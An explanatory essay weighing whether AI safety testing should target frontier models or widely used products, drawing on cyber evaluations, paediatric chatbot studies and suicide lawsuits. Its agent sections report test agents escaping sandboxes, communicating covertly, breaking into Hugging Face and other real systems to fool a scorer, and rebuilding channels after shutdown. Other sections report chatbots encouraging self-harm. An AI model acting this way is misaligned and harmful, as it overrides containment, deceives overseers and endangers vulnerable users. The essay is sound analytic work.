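# Should AI Safety Testing Target the Most Capable Models or the Everyday Harms of Widely Used Ones?

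## What are the two things that AI safety testing could target?

AI safety testing means probing an AI system, before or after its release, to find out what harm it can do or already does. Governments, AI companies, academic researchers and watchdog groups all do some testing, but none has the staff or time to test every system for every harm, so people who work on AI policy argue about what should come first. Some would start with the newest and most capable models, which might help an attacker cause mass casualties or might act outside human control. Others would start with products that millions of people use, because chatbots, image generators and automated decision systems already harm people.

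In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, had early access. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says the Institute's job was to establish whether the model was really a jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and where the risk lay.

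In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers gave the model network access and told it to attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to reach a hidden "flag". No model could complete a puzzle at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and by May a newer version had done so in 6 of 10. But the network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies to small, badly defended networks and doesn't show how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

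The other test involved no hacking at all. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, picked 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots. One investigator played a teenager in crisis, working from scripts about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, and two paediatricians rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had produced them. General assistants gave an appropriate reply in 25 of 30 conversations. Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, managed it in 10 of 45, and pointed the teenager to a specific source of help in only 5. (These figures pool the three scripts, though the ratings were similar across them.)

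*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports a separate simulation in which 3 of 10 therapy and companion bots supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". This simulation also doesn't show whether such replies lead to harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, found no study that had followed real young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide.

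The British exercise was a capability test, in which testers tried to get the best performance they could from a model to learn whether it could do something dangerous at all. The paediatric study was a product test, which measures how often a system behaves harmfully in the form its users encounter.

### Models, systems and products

"AI" can refer to several things, and a test result applies only to the thing tested. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the definitions in laws, standards and research papers, found them muddled, and proposed clearer ones. They define a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that uses them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. The system includes the standing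 instructions that a developer places before every conversation and any database that the model can consult. Filters on inputs and outputs are a borderline case because some contain trained parameters of their own.

A product is a system as a company offers it to the public, including its accounts, age limits and marketing. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that can run on the model GPT-5, and OpenAI can change the model without renaming the product.

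When the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese AI app, stood trial for producing obscene material, the court convicted them and found the app's side at fault, because components around the model had drawn out the behaviour. A test of the model alone could have missed the problem. There is fairly good evidence that such misses are common. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing only the test's format, for instance from multiple-choice to open-ended answers, shifts measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. It argues that nobody can certify a system as safe by testing only its model.

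The safety of a reply also depends on the user. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected replies from three leading models to questions about health and money. The replies scored 5 out of 7 ("safe") when rated for a generic user, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for a highly vulnerable one. An AI model did the rating, and the researchers did not check it against human experts at scale, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

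### What a test can change

A test reduces harm only if someone can act on the result. They have roughly four options: stop or delay the system's release, add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw the system after release.

In 2015, Amazon dropped a plan to automate hiring after it realised that its system was excluding women (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, 2025). Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview by keeping it from the general public. Safeguards are the obvious remedy for many of the chatbots in the paediatric study, where only 9 of 25 had any procedure for verifying age and 8 of the 15 companion apps had no stated policy on self-harm. A system can also be withdrawn after release. Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country in 2023 over the personal data used to train it,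 then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures, though Sun and colleagues note that the data may still have been in the model.

Companies don't always control the models they release or use. The maker of an app often rents its model from another company, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the model's owner may update it at any time, so the product may no longer contain the version that passed the test. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve model parameters that other people have already copied. If the public can download a model, testing it after release is too late to prevent people from obtaining it.

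### Capability and reach are different properties

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A widely deployed product is an AI system that very many people use or are judged by, however capable its underlying model is. For example, an algorithm can score patients for risk without the patients ever using it themselves. Capability and reach (the number of people who use a system or feel its effects) vary separately, so there are four combinations of high or low capability with high or low reach.

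| | Wide reach | Narrow reach |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | ChatGPT, when OpenAI puts its newest model into it | Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 |
| **Low capability** | A companion app on a small model; a sepsis-prediction tool in hundreds of US hospitals | Toronto's tool for predicting unsafe water at public beaches |

The flagship chatbot is a candidate for testing on either view, because its model may be able to do dangerous things and its audience is enormous. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, chose to test ChatGPT because of its audience, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, with 20 prepared prompts each (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*). Although ChatGPT ran on a highly capable model, 44% of its replies to the child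 struggling with self-harm were harmful, according to Zuromski and colleagues.

The two camps disagree about systems that are either highly capable or widely used, but not both. Mythos Preview had almost no public users and could take over a simulated company network. The sepsis tool, which hospitals began using in 2017, is narrow statistical software that could not hack anything. A 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and it did so in hospitals across the country. The companion app in the same cell of the table is a type of product rather than a named case, because Brewster and colleagues sorted chatbots by purpose and traffic. Some companion apps may well run on a frontier model.

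A widely used system can do more harm in total than a less popular one that fails more often. In the paediatric study, companion apps fell short of the top rating for appropriateness nearly five times as often as general assistants (78% of conversations against 17%). But the median general assistant drew about 152 million visits a month, and the median companion app 1.8 million. If distressed teenagers made up the same share of visits to both, the general assistants would produce more bad replies in total. Their share is probably higher on companion apps, since lonely teenagers have more reason to seek out an artificial friend, so we can't tell from visit counts alone which kind of system produces more bad replies.

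Systems with low general capability can still be dangerous, even though the bottom right of the table seems like the place to save money on testing. Toronto's beach tool performed poorly, and beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, but few people would make it the top priority of a national testing programme. However, when researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for poisons, it produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. A tester who looked only at frontier models and popular products would miss that system.

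A model's place in the table can also change over time. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it to the public, so the model went from narrow to wide reach without changing much. A model can also move to the lower row as newer models surpass it. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and a model from that year now belongs in the lower row however many people still use it.

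### Where the dispute came from

The case for special attention to the most capable models took its standard form in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose many contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models partly by their potential danger, as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper gives three reasons for regulating frontier models in particular.

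One reason to target the most capable models is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills have sometimes appeared suddenly, although researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release that the developer never noticed, for example by telling a model to reason step by step. If nobody knows in advance what a model can do, a regulator who watches only hospitals, banks and power stations may miss dangers that arise elsewhere.

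Anderljung and colleagues also argued that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Users keep finding prompts that get around them, and an ability that can cause harm often has good uses too, so a developer cannot just remove it. The remaining reason is proliferation, since many more people can misuse an advanced model than can build one. Training such a model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one costs far less. Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

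In 2023 this argument was about future models. The paper acknowledged that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have the kind of abilities it warned about.

Critics replied in the same year that harms already under way should come first, and they had many examples, many of them from before today's chatbots. A 2019 study had found that an algorithm for identifying high-risk patients gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. In 2025, the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* made a similar case, arguing that debate has focused on models and neglected the products people use, and that attention to new models may distract from those products. Anderljung and colleagues had agreed that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention, and had presented their own proposal as a complement. The two sides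 disagree about which harms should take priority, but hardly anyone on either side denies that the other harms are real.

Since then the two concerns have gradually moved into separate institutions. The California committee's paper, written for a hearing in May 2025, treats them as two legislative subjects. It discusses automated decision systems alongside a bill on notice, appeal and independent audits, and frontier models alongside the literature on catastrophe. It describes the frontier risks as "speculative and remote" for the moment. Eleven months later, the British results on Mythos Preview made "remote" hard to defend, at least for cyberattacks.

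Testing has divided in much the same way. Britain's institute examines advanced models, while a small industry of audit firms checks hiring software. That industry grew after New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring yearly independent audits. Watchdog groups and doctors test chatbots by posing as teenagers. The European Union's AI Act covers both subjects, but it still gives model providers and system providers different duties.

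### Three questions in one argument

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some ask which harm is worse, others which harm testing can reduce, and others which harm needs a new law. A confident answer to one question settles less about the others than it seems to.

Even if a catastrophe outweighs every other harm, one more capability test is not necessarily the best use of a tester's week. The test may be worth a great deal if the company can withhold a dangerous model, but little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable one for anyone to download.

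The same doubt applies to products. Researchers often count a chatbot's reply as safe when it includes a crisis line, yet Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, and none reported calling a crisis line. A company could therefore raise its test score by adding crisis lines to replies without helping anyone. By contrast, an independent test of the sepsis tool before 2017 could have spared hospitals years of missed cases. The developer's own tests had shown high accuracy, and an outside study revealed the failure.

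Whether new law is needed is a separate question from what to test. China convicted AlienChat's developers of an ordinary obscenity offence, and Italy acted against ChatGPT under general data protection rules, so neither country needed a law specific to AI. Anderljung and colleagues thought that existing law should already cover people who deliberately build a narrow system to design poisons, and that the gap lay with general-purpose models whose dangers nobody can assign to a sector in advance. Someone could accept all of this and conclude that the next law should cover frontier models, but still think that the next team of testers should examine companion apps.

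## What harm can the most capable models do?

The argument for testing frontier models first depends on the prediction that dangerous abilities measured in tests will lead to harm outside them. In 2023, no incidents supported this prediction. By December 2026 a fair number did, nearly all of them break-ins to computer systems. Several of the most serious began inside AI companies' own tests. No deaths have been reported from any of the incidents. Whether they support fears of mass casualties, or of AI escaping human control, depends on what else would have to happen for a break-in to lead to a catastrophe.

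### Cyberattacks

A cyberattacker has to choose a target, find a weakness, get in, and move from the first machine to others before they can steal, alter or shut down anything important. To kill many people, an attack would also have to disable something that keeps them alive, such as a hospital's systems or a power grid, for longer than the backups last.

Capability probably matters most in the middle of that sequence, when the attacker works outward through a network. Weak passwords and outdated software are common, and plenty of criminals can exploit them. Working outward takes skilled people's time and many steps, each of which depends on the one before. A model that can do this unaided lets a small group run many attacks at once. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in a test of this part of the sequence.

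The first large public case was a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of Anthropic's findings. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that only some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts.

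The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work and doesn't measure the damage. People still ran the spying campaign and divided it into tasks for Claude. The public facts come mainly from Anthropic, which could see what its users were doing but isn't neutral about its own product. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, refers a little more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" actor.

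Reports of attacks by AI agents became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) In September, Spain's data protection authority reported its first data breach blamed on an agent acting on its own. The agent reportedly logged into a company's network, changed personal records and took invoice data (Help Net Security, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, 2026). The authority's deputy director warned that this account came from the affected organisation and needed further analysis.

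Other reports are harder to assess. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a claim that agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. If true, this would show what the agents can do, whether or not Anthropic had agreed to the attempt. *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (Bureau of AI, 2026) reports a more alarming claim by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. He said on CNN that agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes, and that the company took about four and a half hours to notice. Nobody has independently verified this, and the company's name isn't public.

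The autumn case with the most published detail is a failed attack on the AI company Perplexity. For about two weeks in late October and early November, an agent tried to break in, using more than 40 disposable accounts and at one stage sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent got no private customer data or secrets from Perplexity, although related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two unnamed companies.

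The Perplexity attacker ran the agent with CAIRN, an openly available tool, and wanted credentials for two of the newest frontier models. Someone who has to steal access to the newest models may well be working with weaker ones, in which case testing the newest models before release would not have prevented this attack. But attackers evidently think access to them is worth stealing, which is a reason to find out what they could do with it.

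OpenAI's assessment of its newest model suggests the potential for more serious harm than any of these incidents. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* stated that models of its Astra class "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Six days later, *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach it. OpenAI both defines this level and decides whether a model has reached it. The rating deserves some weight because it invites restrictions and scrutiny that a company would rather avoid, but calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. The rating describes what Astra could do, rather than harm it has caused.

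### Biological and chemical weapons

To kill with a pathogen or a poison, an attacker must choose one, obtain the materials, produce enough, keep it effective and deliver it to victims. A language model mainly contributes information, so it matters most at the step where the attacker would otherwise fail for lack of know-how, which is probably production. Written instructions are easier to get than the experience needed to work out why an attempt failed. A model that could diagnose failures would partly replace an experienced colleague, though it would not supply a laboratory or materials.

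The gravest forecasts concern biology, even though chemical weapons may be easier to make, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. A small release could in principle become a catastrophe, whereas an attacker using poison needs more of it, and more equipment, to harm more people.

When researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, it completed only the first step toward a weapon. Someone would still have had to make and deliver what it proposed. Its output is a good reason to take design tools seriously, but it is poor evidence of how close anyone is to having a weapon.

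There is no publicly confirmed case of a biological or chemical attack that succeeded because of help from a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks were very rare before AI and we would expect a few years without one whether or not the models help. Safeguards may also be preventing the models from helping.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests and from developers' judgements about their own models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one, called CB-2, for novel ones. It treats its most capable models as having reached the lower threshold. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's own safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but stated that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced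 threat actors".

The two statements are compatible, but only narrowly. A model can give significant help to a well-funded group and still fall short of CB-2, and Anthropic decides how much help meets that threshold. An outside expert could draw the line elsewhere from the same results. It also matters who the likely attacker is, because findings about well-resourced groups don't carry over to people with little training, or the reverse. Well-resourced groups are few and could already get furthest without a model, while people with little training are far more numerous and start with much less capability.

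### Agents that go beyond their instructions

To escape human control permanently, an agent would have to meet an obstacle, take a forbidden way around it, gain access to systems outside its task, avoid notice, and keep operating after people tried to shut it down.

Even a model that isn't very capable can take a forbidden way round an obstacle. OpenAI's post describes a system from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. It kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The system was harmless because it couldn't affect anything outside the game. Capability matters most when an agent's shortcut involves somebody else's computers.

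In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, with the usual safeguards switched off. Its models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but many found ways to communicate and get online.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, accounted for roughly 5% of it. Dubach,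 in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records a statement by OpenAI that Astra was not involved.

OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Afterwards they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models and datasets. Such tampering would have spread the damage much further, because other developers download those files.

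The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers, but they assumed in their recorded reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version of the test, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part.

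Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

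Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the investigation. OpenAI also set the scope and could redact non-public information. The evidence on the agents' behaviour is fairly independent, because the investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning. The extent of the damage was outside their scope, and the figures for it come from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The two companies agree on the main points, though Hugging Face hosts other people's data and so has a reason to reassure its customers.

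The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a network with no defenders. The break-in provides some evidence of what agents can do on a defended one. Hugging Face had security staff and automated detection, and the agents still spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. The models were different, so the break-in doesn't establish how Mythos Preview itself would do against a defended network.

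OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

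| Model | What it did | Damage | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package in a public library | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used a security company's stolen credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, concluded that it was still in a simulation and continued |
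| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported another case, in which an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No patient records turned up, so the known damage was small. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, left a test environment or fabricated results. That is too many to dismiss the July break-in as a freak event, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed over the same period.

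### Bad test conditions or dangerous models?

Sceptics can accept the facts above and still blame the tests. Anthropic largely blames the tests for its own incidents, which it considers "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Claude had good reason to think it was in a simulation. It gained access by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, which are little evidence of frontier ability. The incidents were also rare, occurring in about one in every 23,500 runs that Anthropic reviewed.

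The same reading fits parts of the OpenAI case. OpenAI gave its agents problems that may have been impossible, a huge reasoning budget, and none of the safeguards its customers' versions have. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive also saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

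The sceptics also point out that the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims happened because companies were testing dangerous abilities. Running more such tests in poorly sealed conditions would create more chances for the same harm, so some of the money for capability tests should probably go into containing the tests.

But misconfiguration explains Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic had mistakenly left a path to the internet open, whereas OpenAI's agents got past its controls by exploiting previously unknown flaws. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would probably not have got past those controls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

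The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but OpenAI measured it using a test that it designed itself after the incident. The reduction also applies only when the model runs with OpenAI's safeguards. The company expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable ability soon, and people who download a model can run it without safeguards.

The absence of malice did not spare Hugging Face from having to rebuild machines and replace credentials. "Limited damage" is also a less reassuring description because detection was poor. By the time it published, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

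Evidence conflicts on whether more capable models behave better. Among Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target, although Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases. OpenAI found the opposite trend within a single training run that contributed to its research model, where unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on.

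More capable models can also help defenders. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can therefore hinder defenders too, at least until developers find a way to give trusted defenders better access.

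So it is established that agents have gained unauthorised access to real systems without being told to attack them, but the risk of mass casualties is still an inference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital. The worry is reasonable, since an agent looking for a way round an obstacle has no particular reason to avoid hospitals, and many hospitals are surely worse defended than Hugging Face. But stealing a hospital's credentials doesn't by itself hurt patients. They would be hurt only if someone disrupted care and the staff couldn't manage without the computers.

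The evidence that models could cause a lasting loss of control is less direct. One investigator of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) are more reserved in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference's November report. They conclude that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause real harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "remain insufficiently understood". They still recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences might be widespread and hard to reverse.

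The July agents came closest to the end of the chain when they recovered after OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July. The shutdown wiped out their means of communication, and by 8 July agents in new runs had built another. But OpenAI had started those runs itself, before it understood what had happened in the earlier ones. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers to run the model, so the company could stop them by ending the runs. An agent that had copied its own model to computers elsewhere would be much harder to stop. Anthropic found that Claude had not done this in any of its three incidents.

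## What harm do widely used AI products do?

By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for suicides, mental health crises or violence, whereas no deaths have been reported from the break-ins that AI agents carried out. Other widely used AI products have digitally undressed people in photographs, misjudged patients and helped scammers.

An accusation can be sincere, and even true, without telling us much about a product. It helps to grade the evidence in four steps:

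1. **Proximity:** the harm occurs near the product, as when somebody is hurt while using a chatbot.
2. **Frequency:** the harm is common.
3. **Causation:** the product brings the harm about, so the person would have been hurt less if it had behaved differently.
4. **Excess:** people suffer more of this harm than they would without the product.

A product can cause some harm while reducing the total amount of harm. Airbags, for example, have killed some passengers but saved far more. An experiment can also establish that a product causes a small harm before anyone knows how common that harm is.

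### Self-harm among chatbot users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, describes the lawsuit that his parents filed in August 2025, in which they allege that the chatbot advised him on how to do it. Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, lists the complaint's figures. ChatGPT allegedly brought up suicide six times as often as he did, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. (Orlins is a public defender who writes in support of the family.)

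OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron reports that the company argues he broke its terms of use and told the chatbot he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11. It also claims that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis help more than 100 times.

Both accounts could be largely accurate. A boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts was at high risk before he opened the app, but a bad reply also matters most for a user like him. The flags are probably the strongest part of the family's case, because they suggest that OpenAI's software detected the danger during the conversation. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's excerpts against them.

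The Raine case is now one of 12 that a San Francisco judge grouped together in early 2026. The judge paused them until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that February. In five of the first eight cases, the people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so the alleged harm isn't confined to teenagers. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still listed whether a chatbot is legally a product as an unsettled question. No court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths.

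In the best-known case against Character.AI, a companion app on which people talk to invented characters, Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that he was messaging with a bot in the moments before he died, and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that her case settled before the court reached the merits.

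Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s the previous November, and it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of computing and staff costs. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that cites Reuters, says the company's five lawsuit settlements with families were neither final nor paid, so the families may have to seek payment alongside other creditors.

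Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, though Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) stresses that the allegations remain unproven in court. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports a November lawsuit against Google over claims that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. Some of the complaints against OpenAI may concern an older product, because in August 2026 the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections.

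Lawsuits are good evidence that some people used a chatbot shortly before dying by suicide, but they don't reliably show how often this happens, because lawyers choose their strongest cases and most bereaved families never sue. The timing may also be coincidental. Nearly a third of American teenagers use a chatbot daily, so many who die by suicide will have used one recently even if chatbots have no effect.

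The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, in April 2026 is harder to attribute to earlier illness. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police named long philosophical exchanges with AI as a contributing factor. But this is the family's account, and a teenager can hide distress from his parents.

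OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the best estimates of how many users show signs of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, so even a tiny share is many people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
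| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added up. The shares also depend heavily on the software that detects the signs. Suppose 15 users in 10,000 are planning suicide, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of those users and 99% of everyone else. It would find nearly all of the 15 and wrongly flag about 100 others. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives but doesn't give an error rate in its post.

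More importantly, these figures count people in distress, most of whom were presumably distressed before they typed anything. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, according to the US government's annual health survey. A product with 800 million users will have a great many such people among them.

OpenAI can control its model's replies, but a better reply doesn't necessarily prevent a death. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard is open to dispute. Long conversations are a particular weakness, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in them. The Raine complaint describes months of use,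 which a single-question test would not resemble.

Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This is weak evidence, because the survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, but the evidence for harm is about as weak.

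The evidence of benefit is stronger for a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 210 adults with mental health problems either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. Researchers watched the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for ordinary users of companion apps.

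AI products have many suicidal users, but nobody has counted the cases in which a reply made things worse. In some of the lawsuits it is plausible that a product caused the harm, but this has not been proven in any of them. It is also unknown whether AI products have increased the total number of suicides. National statistics are unlikely to show a change, because a few dozen deaths caused or prevented would be too few to detect among the roughly 49,000 suicides in the United States each year.

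### Delusion, flattery and dependence

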